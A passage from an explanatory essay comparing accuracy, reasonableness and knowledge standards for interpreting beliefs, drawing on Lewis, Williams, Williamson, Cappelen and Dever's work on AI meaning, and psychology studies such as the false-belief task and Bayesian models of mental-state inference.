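| We | 90 of 100 | 91/102 ≈ 0.89 | 95/110 ≈ 0.86 |
| Karl | 20 of 20 | 21/22 ≈ 0.95 | 25/30 ≈ 0.83 |

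The two rules nearly agree about what we should think, so either could plausibly describe our own method. They disagree much more about Karl, because his 20 swans do less than our 100 to outweigh each rule's starting assumptions. He is more confident than we are by the rule of succession, and less confident by the cautious rule. In general, if we know only roughly how we reason from a lot of evidence, we can infer rather little about what someone who reasons the same way will conclude from a small amount. Still, if Karl uses any rule of this sort, he does not expect the next swan to be black.

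### Methods that nobody uses

Karl might use some other sort of rule. Lewis requires only that we and Karl share some method, and in 1974 he placed no limit on what it might be. Taken literally, this requirement rules out almost nothing. For example, one method is to follow the rule of succession unless one has seen exactly twenty swans, all of them white, in which case one becomes 95% sure that the next will be black. We and Karl could both be using this method, since it leads from our evidence to our credence of 0.89 and from Karl's evidence to near certainty that he is about to see a black swan. Because no two people have exactly the same evidence, one can invent a method like this for any beliefs Karl might have.

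Requiring the method to be coherent doesn't help. Elliott infers from Lewis's other writings that Lewis had in mind something close to conditionalisation, in which one starts with a probability for every possibility and, on learning something, moves to the probabilities conditional on it. Nobody could have both our total evidence and Karl's, so we can choose starting probabilities that lead to our beliefs given our evidence and to any beliefs we please given Karl's. To rule out the black swan, we have to say that some coherent starting points are unreasonable.

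Lewis later said this explicitly in his 1983 paper *New Work for a Theory of Universals*. He asked for interpretations that give a person attitudes we would think "reasonable for one who has lived the life that she has lived", as Elliott quotes him. He added that there are presumptions about which inductive biases and basic values a person can have. In his 1986 book *On the Plurality of Worlds*, he borrowed Grandy's phrase for a wider purpose, writing of "principles of humanity" that favour some contents of belief and desire over others. For example, he thought that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible, whatever the person's history.

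One of Lewis's limits concerns odd properties. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green and examined before the year 2100, or blue and not examined before then. Suppose we have seen twenty emeralds, all green and therefore all grue. If we apply the rule of succession to "green", we get a credence of 0.95 that the first emerald anyone examines after 2100 will be green. If we apply it to "grue", we get the same credence that this emerald will be blue. We cannot have both credences, and the formula gives us no way to choose between them. Everyone expects green, and Lewis thinks an interpreter should presume that Karl does too. Elliott thinks commentators have made too much of this limit, which was only one of several.

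This seems the right way to save the improved principle, but it changes how the principle works. We need some idea of what is reasonable before we can say which methods count, so Lewis cannot derive what it is reasonable for Karl to believe just from the fact that Karl shares a method with us, as it first seemed he could. Lewis only sketched the part of his theory about what is reasonable, and Elliott says that a handful of short passages is more or less everything Lewis wrote about it.

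### Would or should

Lewis wrote that we should ascribe to Karl the errors we would have made in his place, "or should have made". The traveller's error is one he should have made, since a sensible person with only that timetable would make it too. What people would believe differs from what they should believe only when they reason badly. Suppose Karl watches a coin he knows to be fair land heads six times in a row, and most people in his place would think tails was now due. If we ascribe to him what we would have believed, we would say he thinks tails is more likely than heads, but if we ascribe what we should have believed, we would say he thinks they are equally likely.

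Lewis's formal principle suggests that we should attribute to Karl the beliefs we *would* have in his place, because the common method has to lead to the beliefs we actually have, including our mistakes. But he presents the principle as a way of saying what Karl *ought* to believe, and he tells us to rely on our notions of reason. He may not have thought the difference important. Anyone who realises that her belief about the coin is a mistake will normally give it up, so at any moment our beliefs seem to us the ones we should have.

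The same uncertainty applies to Grandy. Siantonas takes Grandy's principle to mean that if we would believe something unreasonable in another person's position, we should attribute that belief to her. Gibson is less sure, because the one principle Grandy spells out, roughly that people form beliefs about objects that have had some effect on them, looks like a standard of good reasoning. But Gibson finds nothing that commits Grandy to using only such standards, so he goes along with a reading on which people's characteristic bad reasoning counts too. He thinks Davidson, by contrast, relied on standards of good reasoning alone.

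If we want to predict Karl, "would" is clearly better. We shouldn't expect him to think correctly about the coin if hardly anyone does. However, the standard then depends on how people actually reason, which is partly a matter for psychologists, and Lewis wanted his principles to contain only common sense. It is common sense that people generalise too quickly, but almost everybody may also make other mistakes that have gone largely unnoticed.

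Lewis lowered the requirement in 1994, writing that common sense credits people with only "a modicum of rationality". Elliott emphasises that this leaves plenty of room for error. Someone who thinks that tails is due can easily be rational enough, but so can someone who thinks that heads and tails are equally likely, so we can't use the lowered requirement to determine which of these Karl believes. We would have to know more about him than his evidence.

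Interpreters may also disagree about what is reasonable. Suppose one interpreter follows the rule of succession and another follows the cautious rule. The first will say that Karl's credence in a white swan is 0.95, and the second will say it is 0.83. Lewis anticipates the complaint that an interpreter's view of what Karl ought to believe is only an opinion, and asks whether we should instead go by an opinion we do not hold. This is a good reply if the principle is advice to interpreters. But Lewis is asking what makes it true that Karl believes one thing rather than another, and Karl's credence cannot depend on who is interpreting him.

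A better reply is that "we" refers to human beings in general, which is how Elliott reads Lewis. Lewis held that the principles belong to a theory of persons that everybody shares. Common sense doesn't determine whether to start with two imaginary swans or ten, so if nothing else about Karl settles the matter, it is indeterminate whether his credence is 0.83 or 0.95. This is not much of a problem, since Lewis thought exact numerical credences were unrealistic anyway. The reply does depend on Karl's being human, and it leaves open whether a language model shares our inductive method.

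### A bet on the next swan

In practice, interpreters know what people do as well as what evidence they have. Under another of Lewis's constraints, the rationalization principle, the beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl should give him good reasons for his behaviour. If his arm goes up, raising it should be a good thing to do given those beliefs and desires. Ideally, whatever he does should have the highest expected utility of all his options, where expected utility is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by his credence in it. Lewis preferred to work out all of Karl's beliefs and desires this way, treating his speech as one more kind of behaviour, before asking what his words mean. He thought Davidson's approach gave too much weight to language.

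Suppose we offer Karl a ticket that pays a dollar if the next swan is white, and he is willing to pay up to 95 cents for it. The obvious explanation is that his credence is about 0.95 (21/22), as the improved principle predicts. But an interpreter who wants Karl to agree with us can still assign him our credence of 0.89, if she also says that he values money about 2.5 times as much if the next swan is white as if it is not. Our credence corresponds to odds of about 8.3 to 1, and multiplying these by 2.5 gives roughly the 21 to 1 odds that correspond to 21/22. Karl would therefore make the same choices about every small bet on the swan under either interpretation.

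The problem with the second interpretation is the desire it attributes to Karl. Nobody cares more about a dollar because a swan is white, and Lewis requires Karl's basic values to be roughly like ours. So an interpreter who wants to know what Karl believes has to attribute reasonable desires to him too. As Elliott explains, Lewis came to see breaking such ties as the main purpose of the principles of humanity.

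Sometimes a person's evidence and behaviour conflict. Karl might refuse to pay more than 60 cents for the ticket. He may dislike gambling, or suspect that the seller knows something he does not. If there is no sign of either, we have to say either that he has drawn an unreasonable conclusion from his evidence or that he is making an unreasonable choice. In 1974 Lewis told the interpreter to find the best compromise. He accepted that several compromises might be equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief, and that the facts would then be indeterminate. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

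Elliott thinks it misleading to treat charity and rationalization as separate tests, one applied only to Karl's evidence and the other only to his behaviour. In Lewis's later theory, the role of a person's inner states matters most, and that role includes what he would do after getting evidence he has never had. So we can ask what Karl would pay for a ticket if he now saw a black swan. His price will fall from 95 to 91 cents if he follows the rule of succession, and from 83 to 81 cents if he follows the cautious rule. We could learn a good deal about Karl's method from a few facts like these, and would no longer need to assume that it was ours. Reasonableness matters most to an interpreter who knows someone's history but has little idea how she would respond to anything new.

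Looking at inner states also lets us attribute thoroughly unreasonable beliefs to people. Taken strictly, the improved principle makes it hard to see how a man with much the same evidence as his neighbours could believe that they are all spies. Lewis later complained that his 1974 paper was too concerned with the individual. As Elliott reports, he thought that Karl might believe himself a fool, and want to be famous, even if the best interpretation of Karl on his own would not include that belief or desire. As with the defective calculator, this depends on the usual role of the state Karl is in. The same could be true of the man who thinks his neighbours are spies, since he could be in a state that people are usually in when they have some evidence of spying, even though he has none.

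### Dennett and Williams

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends predicting what a person, an animal or a machine will do by treating it as a rational agent and working out what it ought to believe in its situation. As a first approximation, it believes the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. Nothing in Paul's experience has made the man in the garden known to him, so Dennett's rule gives the right answer in the party example. According to Gibson, Dennett uses principles of rationality to connect beliefs and desires with actions, whereas Grandy has us use ourselves as a model.

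Dennett's rule combines accuracy with reasonableness, because it starts with truths and leaves out those the subject could not have learned. Applied to the traveller, it implies that she believes the timetable says 21:40, which is true and which she could have learned. It does not yet imply anything about when she thinks the train leaves, since she could not have learned that it leaves at 21:10, and 21:40 is false. Dennett allows for false beliefs, but he thinks they need a special explanation, such as an illusion or a deception, against a background of true ones. Here the explanation is that people generally believe timetables, and with good reason. But this explanation depends on what it is reasonable to infer, so Dennett has to rely on reasonableness in the kind of case where the two standards lead to different attributions.

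Robert Williams defends a more thorough version of the reasonableness standard. On his 2020 theory, as Siantonas presents it, the correct interpretation of someone is the one that makes the best sense of how she is disposed to act, given her experience. Suppose a man often looks at the BBC Sport website. This makes sense if he wants to know the football scores and believes that the site reports them. It would make equally good sense if he wanted anteaters to belch and believed that looking at the site would make them do so. But his experience supports only the belief about football.

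Williams distinguishes two kinds of rationality. Structural rationality requires only that a person's attitudes fit together, so her beliefs must be consistent and she must do what she believes will get her what she wants. Substantive rationality also requires that the attitudes themselves be reasonable. Williams argues that an interpreter needs substantive rationality. In Williams's example, Lucy has been to York to see a house she wants to buy and is now back in Leeds. We would ordinarily say that she believes the house is still there. But we could say instead that she believes nothing exists beyond what she can currently see and affect, and that this doesn't bother her. On this paranoid interpretation, she believes the house will be there when she arrives on Tuesday, and she signs the contract because she wants to sleep in it that night. Her beliefs are consistent and her actions make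 sense. The interpretation is wrong because it attributes a crazy belief to her.

This is a convincing argument that coherence and behaviour are not enough. It is incomplete as an argument for reasonableness over accuracy, because the house in York does exist, and an interpreter who prefers true beliefs will also reject the paranoid interpretation. But suppose the house burned down an hour ago and Lucy, who has not heard, still believes it is there. An interpreter who follows Williams can explain why she believes this, whereas one who follows the accuracy standard has to treat her belief as an exception.

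Williams also argues that behaving reasonably in the light of experience is not enough for having beliefs. His example is Blockhead, an imaginary creature that responds to everything exactly as an intelligent person would, but by looking up each response in an enormous table. If someone asks Blockhead the time, it finds the entry for that question and says "It is 10am." Williams denies that it believes this. He concludes that we should interpret the inner states that produce a subject's behaviour, and not just the subject as a whole. This conclusion fits well with Lewis's later view, and it means that finding beliefs that would be reasonable for something does not suffice to show that it has beliefs.

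Williams's standard has to be quite demanding. It would also be wrong to say that Lucy has no opinion about whether the house exists at the moment. To explain why, Williams has to say that believing it exists is more rational for her than suspending judgement, and not merely permissible. That seems right if she saw the house last week. If she saw it thirty years ago, it is harder to say whether she ought to believe that it is still standing or keep an open mind. Williams leaves such questions to epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief. Where epistemologists disagree about what Lucy's evidence requires, interpreters who follow Williams may disagree about what she believes.

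## A third standard: what the subject could know

Timothy Williamson thinks an interpreter should look for knowledge rather than true or reasonable belief. Williamson (2004), in *Philosophical 'Intuitions' and Scepticism about Judgement*, rejects Davidson's principle of charity and defends one on which the nature of reference is to maximise knowledge instead of truth. On this view, the correct interpretation of a person is the one that credits her with the most knowledge. Knowing something takes more than being right about it, since a lucky guess is not knowledge. Williamson returned to the idea in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007).

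Williamson's main example, which McGlynn quotes, concerns a man called Emanuel, who is convinced he can read people's characters and life histories in their faces. He looks at a stranger, Celia, and forms a detailed opinion of her. Suppose he judges that she is generous, is a widow and grew up by the sea. All of this is false of Celia but happens to be true of Elsie, a woman he has never seen or heard of.

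| What Emanuel judges | If "she" is Celia | If "she" is Elsie |
|---|---|---|
| She is generous | false | true, but not known |
| She is a widow | false | true, but not known |
| She grew up by the sea | false | true, but not known |
| She is standing in front of me | true, and known | false |
| Number true | 1 | 3 |
| Number known | 1 | 0 |

Emanuel is obviously thinking about Celia. An interpreter who counts truths will say that he is thinking about Elsie, and will become surer of it with every further detail Emanuel imagines. An interpreter who counts knowledge will choose Celia, because Emanuel can see that she is in front of him, and seeing is a way of coming to know things. Guessing at someone's childhood from her face is not a way of coming to know about it, so the three judgements that fit Elsie would be true only by luck.

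The same reasoning works for Paul at the party. He doesn't know that the man with a martini is a philosopher, whichever man he means. But he can see that the man in front of him is holding a glass, and he has no such knowledge of the man in the garden. If we interpret both thoughts as being about the same man, Paul knows more when that man is the one he can see.

Williamson agrees that causes matter here, but he thinks we need to know which ones, so it isn't enough to say that Celia is the cause of what Emanuel sees. In Siantonas's version of the story, the unseen woman is a nurse who helped with the plastic surgery that gave the other woman her face. She is then among the causes of Emanuel's judgements too, but he still isn't thinking about her. A causal theory therefore has to require the right kind of connection. For Williamson, that is one through which Emanuel could get knowledge. His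 standard also covers things that have no effect on us, such as numbers, or the next child to be born into the British line of succession.

Williamson considers a harder version in which Emanuel knows Elsie well, including that she is generous, widowed and from the coast. If "she" means Elsie, he now seems to have three pieces of knowledge, compared with one if it means Celia. Williamson replies that Emanuel is not drawing on what he knows about Elsie when he looks at Celia, so his judgements would not express that knowledge. This is a fair reply, but it requires the interpreter to consider why Emanuel holds a belief, as well as whether it is true.

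### When there is nothing to know

The traveller with the misprinted timetable cannot know when her train leaves, whichever time we say she believes. Her other knowledge, such as that the timetable lists 21:40, is the same either way. We therefore credit her with the same amount of knowledge in both cases, and would do so even if we said she had no opinion about the train.

Siantonas asks more generally how the knowledge standard can allow for false beliefs. Williamson points out that the standard is to maximise knowledge, not to minimise ignorance, so we should expect people to be ignorant of a great deal. But this does not explain why an interpreter should ever attribute a false belief instead of no belief. Siantonas answers that beliefs share parts, as sentences share words. Suppose Tom says that all bloofs are verns, that all verns are miggles, and that some bloofs are not miggles. If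 each word means the same thing throughout, at least one of these sentences is false, so even the interpretation that makes Tom most knowledgeable must include a false belief.

This may help with the traveller. She gains knowledge by using her idea of 21:40 when she reads clocks and notes what the timetable says. If the same idea occurs in her belief about the train, she believes that the train leaves at 21:40. But a defender of accuracy could give the same explanation. It also assumes that beliefs are inner states with reusable parts, and that her belief about the train contains her idea of 21:40 rather than some other idea.

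Williamson developed his own way of breaking ties in reply to an example of M. G. F. Martin's. Someone looks at two identical pink sweets and thinks, of the one on the left, "That's pink." Her thought would be knowledge whichever sweet "that" referred to. Williamson suggests that she has opened a kind of mental file on the left-hand sweet, through which she could easily learn more about it. So in situations close to the actual one, she knows more if "that" refers to the left-hand sweet, and it would be unnatural for it to refer to something different in the actual case.

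However, close situations do not obviously settle what the traveller believes. In one, the printer makes no mistake, and she knows that the train leaves at 21:10. In another, the railway runs the train at 21:40, as printed, and she knows that. She believes the timetable in both situations.

Siantonas builds his own theory on this kind of fact. He proposes that the correct interpretation of someone is the one on which she is best *disposed* to know. In his example, he looks at a phone that shows 9:30 when it is really 10:30. He has no way of knowing the time, but if he believes that it is 9:30, he is following a habit that normally leads to knowledge. Believing that it is 10:30 would make him right, but only through a habit that would normally give him false beliefs. On this theory, then, he believes that it is 9:30, and by the same argument the traveller believes that her train leaves at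 21:40.

Siantonas also gives a reason for looking at dispositions when there is plenty to know. Beatrice lives in Europe before anyone there has heard of Australian wildlife, and she says, "All swans are white." She counts as knowing more if her word "swan" means only European swans, since they are all white. Later she hears about black swans in Australia and readily accepts that some swans are black. Now she counts as knowing more if "swan" means swans of every kind. By Williamson's standard, the word has changed its meaning, but it is more natural to say that she was wrong about swans and has corrected herself. Counting her knowledge over her whole life would give this result for Beatrice, but not for a woman exactly like her who died before the news arrived. The two women surely meant the same thing by "swan", because both would have reacted to the news the same way.

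### Is this reasonableness again?

Believing a timetable because timetables are normally right sounds a lot like being reasonable. Siantonas accepts this, and takes his account of rationality from Williamson. On this account, the basic rule is to believe only what one knows, and a secondary rule is to follow habits that normally lead one to keep the basic rule. Siantonas compares this to keeping promises. Suppose a man promises to be in London by five and catches a two o'clock train that is then badly delayed. He breaks his promise but acts as a reliable person would. Another man makes the same promise but tries to catch a train to Manchester, and keeps his promise by luck because he misreads the board and gets to London on time.

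So when evidence is misleading, the knowledge standard has to be supplemented with reasonableness, but its defenders can say that reasonableness is itself a matter of being disposed to know. Both standards then lead to the same conclusion about the traveller, and the remaining dispute is over whether knowledge explains reasonableness or the reverse.

The knowledge and reasonableness standards might seem to disagree about Hardy, who cannot do much mathematics. There are 21 prime numbers between 100 and 200. This is a necessary truth, so anybody's evidence entails it. If it is reasonable to believe whatever one's evidence supports, an interpreter should be ready to credit Hardy with this belief. That would be wrong, and the knowledge standard explains why: Hardy is in no position to know it. But a defender of reasonableness can reply that a belief is reasonable only if the person holds it for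 good reasons, and Hardy could only be guessing. Siantonas thinks this reply succeeds.

Siantonas calls an outcome "normal" if only its failure to occur would need a special explanation, even if it rarely occurs. A family may normally gather at Christmas, for example, even if a pandemic, a snowstorm or an injury has prevented it in most years. Now suppose the traveller grew up in a region where every timetable is wrong, so that trusting them has never given her any knowledge. Her trust is still a good habit, because only a misprint would need a special explanation.

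McGlynn and others have objected elsewhere that this notion of normality is too weak to support a theory. Lies are common, and it seems odd to call them abnormal while calling a lottery win normal. Siantonas answers that somebody winning is just how lotteries work, whereas lying depends on a general practice of telling the truth. This answer works well for timetables and testimony, which have a purpose. It is less clear how it applies to the ancients who believed that the earth was flat. The earth normally looks flat to people standing on it, and trusting that look never gives anyone knowledge of its shape. We could say that the ancients were following a broader habit of taking things to be the shape they look, which does normally give knowledge. But then we need a way to decide how broadly to describe a habit, and it is hard to see how to do that without asking what it was reasonable for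 them to think.

### McGlynn's objections

McGlynn argues that knowledge doesn't explain whom Emanuel is thinking about, even in Williamson's own example. If Emanuel is unknowingly looking at Celia's reflection in a mirror, his judgement that she is standing in front of him is false too. If that was his only true judgement about her in the original example, he now has no knowledge about either woman, and yet he still seems to be thinking about Celia.

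Emanuel would probably notice other things about her, so McGlynn offers a second case. Jane is taking part in a trial of a hallucinogenic drug and seems to see several people in her cubicle. Only one of them, Helen, is real, and she looks no more real to Jane than the others. Jane happens to keep her attention on Helen and correctly judges that she has freckles and green eyes. McGlynn denies that Jane knows this, because Jane knows that she will hallucinate and so has no good reason to trust her eyes. Jane could also easily have attended to one of the imaginary people and formed a similar but false belief, and on Williamson's own view a belief is not knowledge if one could so easily have gone wrong. Jane is still thinking about Helen, so McGlynn concludes that a causal connection can be enough for thinking about someone without being a source of knowledge.

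Siantonas replies that no other interpretation would credit Jane with more knowledge, so this is another tie. We can break it by considering what she would know in close situations. If the drug wore off, she would go on adding to the same mental file and would then know things about Helen. Emanuel could meet the nurse one day, but he would open a new file for her. So possible knowledge does distinguish the causal connection that matters from one that doesn't.

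McGlynn anticipated this reply and admits that he cannot find a counterexample to it. He objects that it makes the link between reference and knowledge so weak that an opponent of Williamson could accept it. The reply also gives up Williamson's hope of answering philosophers who doubt, for example, whether there are any mountains, by showing that beliefs naturally tend to be knowledge. That Jane could have had knowledge of Helen is no reason to think that most of anyone's beliefs are even true.

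Siantonas thinks the reply is unfinished. Williamson says that if a brain in a vat seems to see a tall woman, it is not thinking about the woman who happens to be standing by the vat, because it has no knowledge of her. But Jane has no knowledge of Helen either. Siantonas argues that the difference can't just be that a drug wears off more easily than a brain gets a new body. A drug that also blocked all signals from Jane's eyes could wear off just as easily, but she would no longer be thinking about Helen. The obvious difference between the two drugs is whether Helen is causing what Jane seems to see, which rather supports McGlynn.

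McGlynn also worries that Williamson's standard might rule out the many false beliefs that people in the past presumably had about science, morality and religion. Williamson says that reference is a natural relation, and that this stops us from interpreting Stone Age people as experts on quantum mechanics. McGlynn answers that this does not ensure that we credit them with the false theories they actually held. Siantonas's point about shared parts helps somewhat with the ancients who took the stars for holes in the sky, since they also knew some things about the stars, but it helps less with the Vikings, who had no such knowledge about Odin.

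### Whose knowledge?

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever adapt Williamson's idea to AI systems. Their example in *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) is SmartCredit, a neural network that classifies a mortgage applicant, Lucie, as "high risk", so she is turned down. They ask what makes this output mean that Lucie is high risk. Most researchers look for the answer in the network's computations. Cappelen and Dever compare this to studying the threads in a dollar bill to find out why it is valuable. They think an output's meaning depends largely on how the system is related to people and its surroundings.

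Philosophers have worked out theories of this sort for human beings, but some appeal to facts, such as our evolutionary history, that have no direct counterpart in SmartCredit. Cappelen and Dever use a version of Williamson's principle to decide how to adapt these theories. They use it to choose among rules for interpreting outputs, rather than to interpret the outputs directly. One such rule is that a name refers to whoever stands at the beginning of the chain of people who have used it.

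They also make a large change to Williamson's principle, choosing the rules that maximise the knowledge of the *interpreter* rather than that of the subject. Their reason is that we attribute meanings to AI systems mainly to learn things ourselves. They do not defend this at length, and they encourage readers to try other principles. They add that AI systems, if they have interests, might want different principles for interpreting one another or us. In his review, Nikhil Mahant describes the book's proposals as high-level observations about how a theory of AI content should proceed.

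Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, move further from Williamson by suggesting that current systems may not know anything themselves, and may instead be tools that help us know more. If so, there is no knowledge for Williamson's original standard to apply to. They also argue that a system might represent things for which we have no concepts. A program that searches medical, weather and traffic records to find out why people in some town are dying younger might identify a cause that fits none of our categories. Even when a language model produces an English sentence such as "Lucie is high risk", the sentence need not mean what we would mean by it.

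This could easily allow any interpretation. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who insists that his pet rock is saying that it is snowing, because that is what quartz crystals mean in rocks. They answer by asking what meanings are for. For instance, we use names to collect and pass on information about distant things, and a rule that traces a name back to its bearer suits that purpose.

It is unclear what their 2021 principle implies about a system that makes mistakes. Suppose SmartCredit learned from faulty records and now classifies many reliable borrowers as high risk. If we want to learn about borrowers, it might be best to interpret "high risk" as something the program does detect, such as a resemblance to people with poor ratings in the old records. Its outputs would then be mostly true. If we also want to learn about SmartCredit, it would help to know that it is wrong about risk and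 why. But we can know this only if its outputs are about risk, and the principle was supposed to help settle whether they are.

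## Which standard people use on one another

Lewis thought the constraints on interpretation come from a theory of persons that everybody shares. If so, we can learn what the theory contains by watching people attribute beliefs to one another. The theory's standard would seem to be accuracy if people often credited others with truths those others had no way of learning, and reasonableness if people attributed to others the errors their evidence would lead them to.

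However, the way people attribute beliefs may be a poor guide to the right standard. An odd attribution may be a mistake in applying the common-sense theory and not part of the theory, just as a mistake in adding up a bill is not part of arithmetic. People would take the attribution back if someone pointed out the mistake. A deeper worry is that the theory itself could be false, as common sense once was about the shape of the earth. Even careful attributions would then show only what people think beliefs are. Davidson could set this evidence aside more easily than Lewis, because he argued from what makes interpretation possible and not from common sense.

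### Maxi's chocolate

The standard test is the false-belief task, which the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. In the best-known story, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The child hearing the story has to say where Maxi will look when he comes back. Wimmer and Perner gave two such stories to children aged three to nine. PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reports that none of the children aged three to four answered both correctly, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Most of the four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly could remember where the object had first been, so forgetting does not explain their mistakes.

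Children who answered correctly could also work out what followed from the false belief. In some stories, the character then wanted to mislead a rival about where the object was, or to tell a friend the truth. In 85% of cases these children said that he would send the rival to where the object really was, and the friend to the empty place.

Maxi's case is much like that of the traveller with the misprinted timetable. Davidson's allowance for explicable error, taken alone, again leaves a tie, this time between the cupboard and the drawer. But few people over the age of seven treat the two answers as equally good.

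Younger children may give the right answer for the wrong reason. When the psychologist William Fabricius added a third, empty box to the story, young children chose the box where Maxi left the chocolate half the time and the other empty box half the time, according to Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs Until Age 6 or 7*. They seem to think only that Maxi will get it wrong because he didn't see the move, which is neither the accuracy nor the reasonableness standard. By contrast, *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* finds that younger children pass as often as older ones if the task does not require them to set aside what they themselves know. These results conflict on when children come to understand false beliefs, but not on which answer they eventually give.

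### The curse of knowledge

Adults can also find it hard to set aside what they know. Psychologists use the term "curse of knowledge" for the tendency to credit others with one's own private knowledge. In *Children Are Cursed*, Susan Birch and Paul Bloom found this tendency in children aged three to five, but only when the child knew more than the other person.

*The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007) looked for the same effect in adults. In its story, Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to another of the four containers, then rearranges the containers so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container. Those who knew only that the violin had moved gave 71% for the blue container and 23% for the red one. Those who knew that the violin was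 in the red container gave 59% for the blue and 34% for the red.

Later studies have mostly found a smaller effect. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven larger experiments and found a Cohen's d of 0.20, compared with 0.47 in the original study. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. In the largest of the seven experiments, knowing that the violin was in the red container raised the estimate for that container from 17% to 22%. Farrar and Ostojić (2018), in *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, found a d of 0.31 from three more experiments.

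*A curse of knowledge or a curse of uncertainty?* (Samuel, 2023) used a similar story about a man called Paul and a ball, and found no effect of knowing where the ball was. But participants who knew only that it had moved assigned a total probability of about 20%, instead of 10%, to the two boxes that had nothing to do with the story. Samuel suggests that they may have transferred their own uncertainty to Paul, though they may also just have thought harder about what he might do.

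The curse of knowledge moves people's attributions towards the truth, which could be a trace of the accuracy standard, but the movement is small, and even in the original study most of the probability stayed on the blue container. People also seem to let their knowledge affect the answer only when they can think of a reason for Vicki to look in the right place, such as her remembering the spot. When Birch and Bloom's participants knew that the violin was in a purple container, which stood somewhere new, they did not reliably give that container more probability than people who knew only that the violin had moved. A general preference for true beliefs should have favoured purple as much as red, although the estimates for purple may have been too low to show much. And if Samuel is right about uncertainty, the interpreter's own state of mind influences the attribution, whether or not it contains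 the truth.

### A student looking for lunch

In the false-belief task, the story makes the subject's evidence plain. Usually an interpreter has to work out someone's beliefs and desires together from what they do. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, studied how people do this. Their participants watched animations of a student choosing among a Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck. The campus has two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he liked Mexican food best and had probably expected, falsely, to find the Mexican truck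 behind the building.

Baker and colleagues explain such judgements with a model that starts from how a rational agent would behave and reasons backwards, using Bayes' rule:

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percepts, old belief) × P(percepts | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

The first factor is how likely the student is to act as he does, given that he wants a good lunch and that every step takes a little effort. He usually takes the best option but sometimes doesn't. The second is how he should revise his beliefs based on what he sees. The third is what he can see, which is whatever is in his line of sight. The last is how probable the observer finds each combination before the student moves.

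In a simplified example with invented numbers, the observer considers only two possible favourites and two possible expectations, and at first treats all four combinations as equally likely. The student is much more likely to set off round the building if he expects to find his favourite there, and much more likely to turn back if the Lebanese truck is not his favourite.

| Favourite | Expected behind the building | Chance of setting off | Chance of turning back | Product | Final probability |
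|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | Mexican | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.855 | 78% |
| Mexican | Lebanese | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.190 | 17% |
| Lebanese | Lebanese | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 4% |
| Lebanese | Mexican | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 1% |

Dividing each product by their total, 1.1, gives the final column. The observer concludes that the student probably expected the Mexican truck.

Baker and colleagues compared their model with three others. In the first, called TrueBelief, the student already knows where every truck is. In the example, this leaves only the two rows in which he expects the Lebanese truck. The observer can still infer that he prefers Mexican food, since 0.190 is much larger than 0.045, but has to treat the walk round the building as a mistake. In the second, the student doesn't mind how far he walks. The third leaves out the student's mental states and predicts people's answers from simple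 cues, such as which way he moves. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is none.

| Model | What he wants | What he believed | Where the carts are (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
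| Movement cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

In the second experiment, 176 people had to work out the locations of three food carts from the path of someone who could see them. They knew that he liked cart A best, then B, then C, and that A or B might be closed. When he looked north, went west, and then returned north to eat, most people inferred that B was in the north and A in the west. He must have passed over B to look for A and found A closed, because if he had found C in the west he would have gone on to look for A in the east. This inference works only if he believes what he has seen. A defender of the knowledge standard could fairly claim this result as support, since people here treated seeing as a way of knowing.

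TrueBelief is bad at predicting which beliefs people attribute, but it is much cruder than any philosopher's accuracy standard. Wilson and Davidson both allow us to attribute false beliefs when a person's words or actions warrant it. A fairer rival would initially give true beliefs a higher probability, which the student's behaviour could outweigh. The full model treats his possible initial beliefs as about equally likely. Baker and colleagues have published their data, so someone could test whether a moderate bias towards truth improves the fit.

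The full model also differs somewhat from Lewis's principle. The student must revise his beliefs rationally, but he can start out expecting the Mexican truck for no reason. In Williams's terms, the model requires structural rationality but little substantive rationality. The results on beliefs alone do not show that people reason in this way, since the movement cues predict those judgements almost as well. The case for the full model depends on its success at all three tasks, and the judgements about beliefs and desires come from only 16 people.

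Later research applies the same approach to other evidence. Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, had people use someone's emotional reaction to an outcome to infer what that person had wanted and expected. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, model what we infer from traces of behaviour that nobody saw, such as a door left open by someone in a hurry.

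### Sunak's supporters

*An Epistemic Principle of Charity in Informal Argument Evaluation* (Madsen, Oaksford and colleagues, 2024) tests charity more directly. In the first study, 232 people read short dialogues containing arguments, many of them fallacious. Some rated how convinced they themselves were, from 0 to 100, and others rated how convinced a character in the dialogue should be. The averages were 46 and 47. This suggests that people expect others to respond to an argument as they do, but it does little to show whether they use accuracy or reasonableness as the standard, because participants had no private knowledge of the truth to attribute to the character. Asking how convinced someone *should* be also invites a judgement about good reasoning rather than about what the character would actually think.

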